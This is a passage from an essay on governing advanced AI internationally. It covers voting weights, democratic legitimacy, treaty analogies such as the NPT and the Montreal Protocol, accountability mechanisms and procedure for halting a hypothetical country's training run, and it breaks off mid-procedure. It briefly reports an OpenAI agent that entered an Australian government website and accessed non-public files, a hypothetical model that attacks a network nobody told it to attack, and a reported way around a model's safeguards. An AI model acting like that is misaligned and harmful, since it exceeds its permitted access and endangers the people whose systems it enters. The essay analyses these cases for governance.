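A third kind of equality gives each citizen the same chance of changing the result. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the probability that one person's vote decides the national result in a country with *n* voters is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, suggested in 1946 that a country's weight in a world assembly should be proportional to √*n* to cancel this effect. India, with roughly 150,000 times Tuvalu's population, would then have about 390 times its weight. But real voters do not choose at random, and the formula can't give Chinese citizens influence over a government they did not elect.

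Requiring a majority of both states and people protects small countries and large populations. The EU's Council uses such a rule, normally requiring the support of 55 per cent of governments representing 65 per cent of the population. The disadvantage is that either the world's 97 smallest states or its seven largest could block a decision. An agency that needed a double majority for every halt order would stop fewer harmless runs but might also fail to stop a dangerous one.

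Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, only the United States and China would have a vote at first. About 22 per cent of the world's people live in those two countries, and only the Americans among them, about 4 per cent of the world, could vote their government out.

### What companies cannot supply

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal ask what people should control democratically in AI, who should take part, and how. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they say that both the development and deployment of AI should arguably be under democratic control, because AI affects everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they assume that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy and conclude that much existing global AI governance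 lacks important properties needed for legitimacy.

*The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* argues that the people affected by AI should together control the aims of AI policy as well as its methods, with a direct or indirect say on equal terms. It criticizes public debate for asking which institution would best prevent bad outcomes, as if the aims were already settled. On methods, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) compares voluntary principles with binding law and argues for robust legal frameworks. It also warns that control by a few powerful states and companies could entrench global inequality.

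The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would satisfy the preference for binding law but not the demand for an equal say in the agency's purpose. Its defenders can answer that nobody needs a vote to endorse the goal of preventing extinction. That may be true, but a vote is still needed on how much useful AI to give up for a given reduction in the risk, because people who share the goal disagree about that.

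AI companies already have much of the influence that the public lacks. Erman and Furendal distinguish the epistemic authority companies get from technical knowledge, the market authority they get from economic power, and the moral authority of organisations that people trust because of their aims. None of these is democratic authority, which a body gets either directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, when elected representatives delegate it. Nobody has authorised a technology company to make rules for others, and a company would still lack that authorisation even if it carefully passed on the public's concerns.

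A company can still be what Erman and Furendal call an agent of democracy by supporting values such as transparency and accountability, unless its commitments are only an attempt to win customers' trust. Their example of a private body with delegated authority is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with the laws of war under the Geneva Conventions. They think companies are unlikely to receive such a role. Their argument is compatible with using a company's engineers as advisers, as long as nobody treats the engineers' agreement as the public's.

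Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, took a similar position before the Security Council on 23 September 2026. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he said, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them. Participation in the meeting itself was narrow. Apart from member states' representatives, as IPS Journal points out, the speakers were three company executives and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. None of these four was a woman or came from civil society or the Global South.

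### The American argument

At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, defended national democracy against international control. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He told the other governments to do the same for their own people. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had already described his speech in India as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

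Kratsios spoke of sovereignty, but his argument can also appeal to people who value democracy but care little about sovereignty. Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates AI badly, but not an international regulator. If Dahl was right that citizens have little control over international bodies, Americans would lose some self-government by moving AI regulation to one.

Kratsios also said that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. That is a reason to give any regulator enough experts, but it applies equally to national legislatures and the UN. It is also unclear how much American representatives will legislate. Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In October he appointed four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but Stan (2026)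 reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. This does not refute Kratsios, since an elected government can decide not to regulate, and voters can judge it for that.

The strongest reply is that American voters choose for Americans, but American AI also creates risks for people who cannot vote in the United States. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, responding to an earlier speech by Kratsios, asks how sovereignty would protect even Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with the help of AI. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia's parliament can forbid such intrusions, but it cannot inspect an American data centre to prevent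 another.

Democracy within each country is therefore not enough to make a cross-border risk acceptable to the people who bear it. But a global regulator would not necessarily be more democratic. If the agency wrongly halted a run in the United States, Americans would bear the loss but could not remove the officials responsible. Both arrangements leave somebody without a vote, so the choice has to depend partly on how serious the risk is and how easily those harmed can get a mistake corrected.

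Governments could also agree on standards and leave enforcement to each country. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that his government would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Common standards would leave Congress in charge of American companies, but foreigners would still depend on Congress to enforce the standards.

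### Could elected bodies control a halt order?

A parliamentary vote before every halt would usually come too late. With 10,000 chips, Arcadia's run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, and few parliaments could examine the evidence and debate it in that time. They could vote afterwards instead. Germany has a similar rule for its armed forces. The government normally needs parliament's approval before sending troops into armed operations abroad, but in an emergency it can send them first and must bring them home if parliament refuses.

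An AI agency could likewise order an immediate halt that ended after thirty days unless elected representatives confirmed it. If Arcadia's 1,000 chips cost 2 dollars an hour each to rent, leaving them idle for thirty days would cost

1,000 × 24 × 30 × 2 = 1.44 million dollars

The company might lose much more if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. But representatives would have time to hear the company's defence.

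The expiry would have to be automatic. A 1973 American law requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after sixty days, or ninety in some circumstances, unless Congress authorises them to stay. In 2011 the Obama administration kept taking part in the Libyan campaign beyond that limit without authorisation, arguing that the operation did not count as hostilities. An agency that could define its own deadline might also continue past the intended limit.

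Deciding whose representatives should vote is harder. Arcadia's parliament would often side with Arcadia's company, and giving that parliament a veto would make every halt voluntary. A joint assembly of members from many national parliaments would avoid this. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, already has such an assembly, which elects the court's judges. IPS Journal describes another possible model, the OECD's convention against bribery, whose members approve reports on each country by consensus minus one. Under that rule, Arcadia could not block a halt alone, but it could with one ally.

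A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and then make recommendations. A global assembly on climate change, held in 2021, had 100 members. If everyone has the same chance of selection, such an assembly treats people as equals without relying on their governments to speak for them. But with only 100 members, chance could make support for a proposal ten percentage points higher or lower in the assembly than among the public. An assembly that meets for weeks also cannot make decisions needed within hours, such as whether to stop a financial run.

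It could settle in advance how many harmless runs are worth stopping to prevent one disaster. Let *p* be the probability that a run is dangerous, with *M* and *F* again the costs of a miss and a false halt. Letting the run continue has an expected cost of *pM*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Stopping is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the assembly decided that one miss was as bad as twenty false halts, the agency would stop any run with a probability of danger above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. It could apply that rule within hours.

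This would leave the value judgement to ordinary people, but the agency's experts would still estimate *p*. If they put it at 10 per cent and Arcadia's assessors put it at 2 per cent, the same rule would stop the run on one estimate and allow it on the other. The assembly's members would also lack democratic authority in Erman and Furendal's sense until elected bodies delegated it to them. National parliaments could delegate it by voting to adopt the assembly's figure, and voters who thought the figure too strict or too lenient could then vote out the members of parliament who adopted it.

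## What would be fair between states?

Even if every government had a vote on AI rules, the majority could make a few countries bear most of the burden. A fair procedure gives Arcadia a real part in setting the limit on training runs. Whether the distribution is fair depends on how Arcadia's gains and losses under that limit compare with those of other countries. The rules apply equally if the agency would stop an American run for the same reasons it stops Arcadia's.

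An agency can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose Arcadia votes against a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training, loses, and sees the agency enforce the limit impartially. Arcadia has little reason to complain about the procedure or the enforcement. But it could still object that companies elsewhere may already own models trained with far more computation, while it may never have one.

### Franck and his critics

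In his influential 1995 book *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the American lawyer Thomas Franck divided fairness into right process, which he called legitimacy, and distributive justice. The two can conflict, because a settled process favours stability, while justice may require change.

Franck thought states had to work out what was fair by discussion, under two conditions. The first is that no participant may use a claim as a trump, so Arcadia could not end a debate about its run by invoking sovereignty, nor could the agency by invoking extinction. The second is that an inequality must also benefit those who receive less, at least in proportion to what it gives those who receive more.

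Scholars in a school called Third World approaches to international law doubt that states have ever held such a discussion as equals. Antony Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), argues that colonialism shaped the idea of sovereignty. Nineteenth-century European jurists reserved full membership of the legal order for "civilised" states. They recognised the power of African and Asian rulers to sign away territory but not their right to keep Europeans out. When the colonies became independent, they inherited rules on property, debt and investment that they had not helped to write.

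A rule's origins do not settle whether it is fair now. The ban on conquest protects weak states more than strong ones, whoever drafted it, and the Indian lawyer B. S. Chimni, a leading member of the school, thinks weak countries can use international law to protect themselves. The critique is most useful as a warning about rules that are the same for everyone only on paper. For example, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to all 193 members of the UN, but some already have models that the others would be forbidden to build.

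### Five states with the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been a test of this kind of arrangement since 1970. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party must do without nuclear weapons and accept inspection.

In return, the treaty contains two promises. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those able to share equipment and knowledge to do so. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

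The procedure behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was less one-sided than critics sometimes suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting, but the General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty did give the five nuclear powers lasting privileges, since each can block any amendment. The other parties' best protection was an expiry date, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it.

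The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 in 2025, so the promise to disarm in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been partly kept. But all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, later sued Britain for breaking this duty. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight on whether a dispute existed, and the court's president ended the case with a casting vote.

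Exporters have not applied the rules on nuclear trade evenly. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, still agreed at American urging to let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology. Countries that had joined the treaty and renounced nuclear weapons could reasonably ask what they had received in return.

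Defenders of the treaty reply that it makes everybody safer. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of the difference. Even so, a country without the bomb gains a great deal if its neighbours do not have it either.

Whether the arrangement passes Franck's test depends on what it is compared with. Nearly every country is better off than it would be if dozens of states had nuclear weapons, though most are worse off than they would be if the five had disarmed. The shared gain in safety is therefore a good argument for stopping the spread of weapons, but it does not justify the five keeping theirs indefinitely, so a two-tier order is much easier to defend as a transition than as a permanent arrangement.

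### Longer deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol also treats countries differently, but it requires the rich ones to act first. They had to stop using CFCs, the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had until 2010.

A fund created in 1990 pays developing countries' agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of complying. If refitting a refrigerator factory would cost 10 million dollars with CFC equipment and 12 million with equipment for a substitute, the fund would cover the 2 million difference. It began with 160 million dollars for 1991 to 1993, and donors promised up to 80 million more if other large countries joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For 2024 to 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of 965 million dollars. Seven developing and seven developed countries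 run the fund, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries longer to phase out CFCs. This was fairer than one deadline for all, because rich countries had done most of the damage and could best afford to stop. Rich countries also benefited from terms that poorer ones would accept, since CFCs from a Chinese factory would have damaged the ozone layer over Europe too. A similar agreement on AI may be harder to reach, because industry had substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable price and there may be no substitute for the most capable AI models.

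The longer deadlines would not work for dangerous training runs. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so the world could tolerate some extra CFCs for fourteen years. If one training run could cause a catastrophe, giving Arcadia fourteen more years to attempt it would defeat the purpose of the ban. A fair AI treaty would have to compensate latecomers in some other way.

### Who makes the rules for AI?

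According to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, only seven countries take part in all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and 118 take part in none. The World Internet Conference, based in China, uses these widely repeated figures in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) to argue that a few countries dominate.

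The advisers checked which governments had endorsed or joined each of seven statements and processes from outside the UN, dated between 2019 and 2024. The seven included the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed or joined all seven.

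Those countries are the G7, and one item in the sample is a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have scored seven out of seven, however active it was. That figure therefore reflects the makeup of the sample more than the level of participation.

The figure of 118 is more informative. It includes none of the 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others group, but 92 of the 108 in the African and Asia-Pacific groups. It still exaggerates the exclusion, because the sample left out regional work like the African Union's and UN texts like UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Some states also choose not to sign, as the United States and Britain did with the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

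The sample is also out of date. On 6 and 7 July 2026 the UN held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. A country that attends still has little influence if it lacks the means to take part in the technology. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) notes that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. It also describes how EU rules spread to countries that did not help write them and may not have the officials to enforce them.

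These countries have some power. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that India, Singapore and others could matter a great deal to efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. They might host the computers that train advanced models, or the people who adapt freely available ones. Developing countries have changed global bargains before, for instance by arguing that public health should come before patents. If they came to see advanced AI as essential to their development and a ban as an attempt to keep it from them, AI developers could find willing hosts outside the treaty.

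### Would a freeze lock in the leaders?

Suppose an American company has already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP when a limit of 10²⁴ takes effect. It used 100 times as much computation as Arcadia may now use. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, Arcadia could match the older model legally after *t* years, where

3ᵗ = 100, so *t* ≈ 4.2

But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's restrictions on research would close this legal way to catch up.

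A higher limit looks fairer at first because it would initially bind only the leaders. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a binding agreement that covers only models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and show capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. It compares this to the rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which set common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy and left the rest to national regulators. Arcadia's run would be about 80 to 800 times too small to be covered.

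Stauffacher argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. This is true only if the threshold keeps pace with the danger, which is why he wants regular reviews. If the reviewers lowered the threshold as methods improved, it would begin to restrict Arcadia at about the time Arcadia was ready to build a dangerous model. Wherever the threshold starts, a limit that remains effective stops latecomers from acquiring an ability that others already have.

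Arcadia can then ask why a model that is too dangerous for it to build is safe for an American company to keep. If the existing model has passed years of testing and use, a reasonable answer is that nobody knows how a new one will turn out. But this does not justify keeping Arcadia from using the tested model. If the finished model is itself the danger, the company that owns it should have to give it up too.

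### What latecomers are owed

Arcadia can deserve payment for stopping a run, because it often gives up something it could have used safely, mostly for other people's protection. If the agency stops every run with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, about twenty of every twenty-one runs just above that line will be harmless. If the agency stopped only dangerous runs, Arcadia would deserve nothing, just as a factory owner deserves no payment for not poisoning a river.

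In the earlier example, a mistaken halt costs Arcadia 300 million dollars, while nine-tenths of the harm from a dangerous run that is missed falls on other countries. If Arcadia and those countries split the cost of the halt in proportion to the protection each received, the other countries would pay 270 million dollars and Arcadia would pay 30 million.

Paying for halted runs would tempt companies to plan runs just to have them stopped. The Montreal fund faced a similar problem and refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995. An AI fund could avoid the problem by giving countries access to useful AI whether or not they had a run to stop.

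Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject a binding agreement without such access, because the leading countries will seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology, but he also treats it as a warning, because many developing countries think the nuclear powers failed to keep it. He wants the access to be funded and provided early. Countries could share regional data centres and adapt existing open models to their own languages and health systems, which costs far less than training new ones. He also wants development banks to pay for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose makers have published its weights (the numbers that make up the model), training data and training methods.

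Governments could share safety testing as well. Gabriel Accascina, formerly of the UN Development Programme, notes that British and American institutes test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and asks why the other 191 states should go without this assurance. He proposes a small UN evaluation unit, which would first invite companies to extend those agreements to it. This would be cheap and would not require giving anyone a copy of a model. But the companies could decline, and some results would have to stay secret because they would show people how to misuse the model.

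| What Arcadia receives | Who could withdraw it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a foreign model over the internet | The company or its government | Sudden loss of a service that Arcadia depends on |
| Its own copy of a model | Nobody | Someone removes the safeguards |
| Time on a regional data centre | The host country | Another site that could hide a forbidden run |
| A part in safety testing | The company | Leaks of dangerous findings or trade secrets |

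Giving countries their own copies of an AI model ensures that nobody can withdraw their access, but it also prevents anyone from controlling how they use the model. An agency might therefore share copies only of models that testers consider safe even without safeguards, and let countries use stronger models only remotely.

### Nineteen days in June

Remote access to another state's AI can end quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American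 official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Earlier export controls had covered the chips and tools behind AI rather than foreigners' access to AI itself, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check it.

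Selected American companies and agencies got access back first, when the US government let them use Mythos 5 in late June. The government lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and access was to begin returning the next day, nineteen days after the order (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

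The interruption was short, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But British customers lost access to Fable 5 even though Britain is a close ally and its AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before release. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

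If Arcadia had given up its own training run in return for access to Fable 5, such an order would have left it with neither. A treaty could require notice, published reasons and an independent review, with a short exception for emergencies. It could also forbid governments from cutting off foreigners while their own companies keep using the same model. The United States would probably object that American security agencies need dangerous tools first to prepare defences. That might justify a brief head start for a few defenders, but not for American business in general.

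### When one state stays ahead

A rival's AI model might threaten a country's independence, which is more serious than the inconvenience of losing access to a model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the fear that the United States could use powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" to use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They are not at all sure that such an advantage is possible, since the United States would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to a tolerable level. Even so, a rival that expected trampling might start a war to prevent it.

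A halt could make this fear worse. Patell and Guest observe that rivals may need less reassurance if they expect the American lead to be temporary. If the United States had already built a much stronger model, a lasting ban on large training runs would remove that expectation. Its rivals would keep their legal sovereignty, but they would have promised not to build the kind of model that might protect it. The danger would be even greater if the agency could stop Arcadia's runs but not American ones.

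The leading state could promise not to exploit its position, but such promises are hard to believe. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a state's present behaviour is poor evidence of how it will act once it is far stronger. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of value in reputation by breaking the promise and gain 100 by dominating its rivals. A government that planned to dominate them would make the promise as readily as one that did not, so the rivals would learn almost nothing from it. There is also a type shift problem, because a president who made the promise sincerely may change course or leave office.

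Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States wants to use one. Reassurance then only has to make an attack look like the worse choice. They also discuss measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, though some depend on technology that does not exist yet. Their argument is based on American security and the American interest in avoiding a war, but the same problems would arise if China were ahead.

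To be fair in these conditions, a halt would have to restrict the leader's use of its existing models, at least for military purposes, as well as stop new training. Inspectors would need enough access to confirm this, which the leader would resist for fear of losing its secrets. The treaty could proceed in stages, with each new restriction on the other states taking effect only after inspectors had confirmed a matching step by the leader. Arcadia could then stop its training run without trusting a promise that a future American president might break.

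## To whom must an international authority answer?

Fair terms in a treaty would not protect Arcadia from an agency that misapplied them. If inspectors misread a test and stopped a harmless run, Arcadia would need someone who could make them explain, correct the mistake and pay for the damage.

Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) defines accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. On this definition, accountability comes after the act. The American president's veto is a check, because it stops a bill before it becomes law, whereas Congress's power to impeach the president is a form of accountability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give the United States and China both a veto over the agency's halt orders, which is a check, and the power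 to dismiss its director-general, which is a form of accountability. Unilateral force does not count as accountability, even if a country that bombs a laboratory says it is holding the owners accountable.

### Those who give power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane describe a delegation model, in which officials answer to those who gave them their power, and a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. The two models can conflict. Governments created and fund the World Bank, so the delegation model justifies forcing out a senior official who badly antagonises the United States. Under the participation model, the bank should answer to the poor people affected by its projects.

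Governments can delegate authority to an agent, who does what they want, as an employee does, or to a trustee, who uses her own judgement within the duties of her office, as a judge does. A trustee may have to defy the governments that appointed her. Inspectors have to be trustees, because their measurements are worthless if governments can tell them what to find.

States do not always accept this. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, after he clashed with the United States over inspections. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart note in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005) that an international tribunal upheld parts of his complaint the next year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty on the book site, would let two-thirds of an AI agency's council recall its director-general,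 and it lists no required grounds.

Participation is harder to arrange, because the world has no organised public. OPEC's decisions affect everyone who buys petrol, but it would be impractical to include them all in its meetings. Grant and Keohane therefore look for narrower mechanisms and find seven already in use. The last column applies them to AI.

| Mechanism | Who judges whom | Grant and Keohane's example | Possible use in AI |
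|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors judge subordinates | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff | Dismissing an inspector who hid evidence |
| Supervisory | States judge an organisation | The executive boards of the World Bank and International Monetary Fund | Recalling the agency's director-general |
| Fiscal | Funders judge those they fund | Governments withholding UN dues | Cutting the agency's budget |
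| Legal | Courts judge officials and agencies | The International Criminal Court | Annulling an unlawful halt order |
| Market | Investors and consumers judge firms and governments | Lenders refusing to finance developing countries during financial crises | Customers leaving a developer that defies the agency |
| Peer | Similar organisations judge one another | A marine certification body checking Greenpeace's claims about a Shell oil installation | National safety institutes repeating the agency's tests |
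| Public reputation | The public and other organisations judge anyone | America's loss of influence when it acts alone | Publishing the agency's error rates |

Grant and Keohane conclude that bodies such as the World Bank are more accountable than most companies and campaign groups, but mainly to powerful states. Great powers answer to little more than the opinion of others, which did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. In 2005 the World Trade Organization was the main exception because it could hold great powers to account, but it has had no working appeal court since 2019.

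An AI agency could be strictly accountable to two governments and still treat Arcadia badly. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, argues that accountability does not by itself include impartiality, and that a legitimate institution must also provide due process and treat similar cases alike. Of the seven mechanisms, only a court could give a weak state a binding decision against the agency without help from stronger states.

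### Notice, reasons, a hearing and review

International bodies increasingly write detailed rules and decide individual cases, as a government department does, but often without the courts and parliaments that control a department at home. Kingsbury and colleagues call the principles that are starting to fill this gap "global administrative law". Under these principles, a body should give those affected notice of a decision and a chance to be heard, explain its reasons, and allow independent review of the result. In some fields, its decisions must also be proportionate to their purpose.

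In a dispute over sea turtles, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal opportunity to be heard. The Basel Committee, where central bankers set standards for banks, has published drafts, invited comments and explained its revisions. An athlete accused of doping can present her case, receives a written decision with reasons, and can appeal to a sports tribunal.

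Kingsbury and colleagues did not claim that these principles formed a unified body of law. In 2005 the principles gave weak protection where the stakes were very high. The Security Council had no independent body to review its sanctions, so a suspended sprinter had better safeguards than someone whose bank accounts the Council had told every government to freeze.

### Yassin Kadi's frozen assets

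On 17 October 2001, a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. All UN members had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list, and the EU froze Kadi's two days later. Nobody had given him a hearing or shown him the evidence.

He sued in the EU's courts that December. In 2005 the lower court ruled that it could not review a measure that merely carried out the Security Council's orders, unless the measure broke one of the few rules of international law that allow no exceptions. It found no such breach.

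The higher court reversed this on 3 September 2008. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the judges accepted that a freeze has to come without warning, or the owner could move the money. But they found that the authorities should have given Kadi their grounds as soon as possible afterwards, and never did. The court held that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair the procedure, and noted that the freeze might still prove justified.

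In October the UN committee released a summary of its reasons, alleging that a foundation Kadi had directed had links to al-Qaeda. The European Commission sent him the summary, considered his reply and relisted him in November. Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* reports that the judges thought a review that ignored the evidence would be only "a simulacrum" of one.

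In its final judgment, on 18 July 2013, the court examined the reasons one by one and found no evidence for any of them, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The Commission could not have produced any evidence, because it had only the UN's summary.

### The Ombudsperson

By then the UN had changed its procedure. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for this list. Under the original rules, which the European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) describes, the Ombudsperson gathered information from governments, talked to the person seeking removal, and reported to the committee. The committee decided by consensus, so at first any one of its fifteen members could keep a name on the list.

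The Security Council strengthened the Ombudsperson's office in 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal now takes effect after sixty days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member takes the question to the Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after such a review, almost eleven years after he went on it.

This is a real improvement, but the Ombudsperson is not a court. The Security Council can overrule a recommendation, governments can refuse to share their intelligence, and the office covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. The Ombudsperson also cannot award compensation to someone who should never have been on the list.

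### Should a regional court review a universal body?

The best objection to the *Kadi* judgments, which the lower court accepted in 2005, is that Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above those under any other treaty. If European judges can set aside an asset freeze, so can judges in every other region, each applying their own idea of rights, and terrorists' bankers will move the money to wherever the courts are most lenient. The EU's court had also refused to defer to the UN, as Germany's constitutional court would later refuse to defer to the EU's court.

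The European Court of Justice replied that it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, so the Security Council's resolution kept its priority in international law. The legal distinction is neat, but it would not have helped EU governments, which would have broken the UN Charter if they had obeyed the court and released the money.

A better reply is that the Security Council left review to others by providing none itself. If the UN had a procedure that protected people about as well as those of regional courts, the courts could defer to it and would have much less reason to intervene. The judgments also seem to have done some good. The Council created the Ombudsperson's office soon after the first one, although governments and other courts were also pressing for reform.

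The case for a single reviewer is stronger for AI than for asset freezes. Money that escapes a freeze in one region does limited damage, but a dangerous model finished in one region could harm people everywhere. One international tribunal should therefore review all halt orders. Regional courts would have good reason to leave that review to the tribunal only if it were independent of the agency that issues the orders.

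### Cholera in Haiti

Kadi could at least sue the EU, but the UN itself has immunity from national courts. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a base for Nepalese UN peacekeepers, after sewage from the base had contaminated a river. About 800,000 people fell ill and nearly 10,000 died.

In 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for some 5,000 cholera victims in Haiti. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity but also requires it to provide a way to settle private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti called for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the claims, saying they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. American courts then dismissed a lawsuit, holding that the UN kept its immunity even if it had not provided another way to settle the claims.

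In December 2016, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's role in the cholera outbreak and announced a 400-million-dollar plan to fight the disease and help its victims. Governments funded only a small part of the plan. In Grant and Keohane's terms, reputational accountability eventually produced an apology, but legal accountability failed completely.

An AI agency would still need some immunity, or Arcadia's courts could jail the inspectors who stopped Arcadia's run. Kingsbury and colleagues describe a 1999 case that suggests a compromise. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from German courts, partly because the workers suing it had other possible remedies. A treaty could similarly make the AI agency immune from national courts only while its own tribunal was hearing claims.

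### One halt order, step by step

Suppose Arcadia has joined a treaty with such a tribunal. Its company has cut the planned run to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just within the limit of 10²⁴, and has used 6.8 × 10²³ after twenty days. Inspectors test a saved copy of the model, and it breaks into a computer network that nobody had told it to attack. A defensible procedure might then go as follows:

1. The inspectors record the test, seal the copy and compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file. A second team repeats the test.
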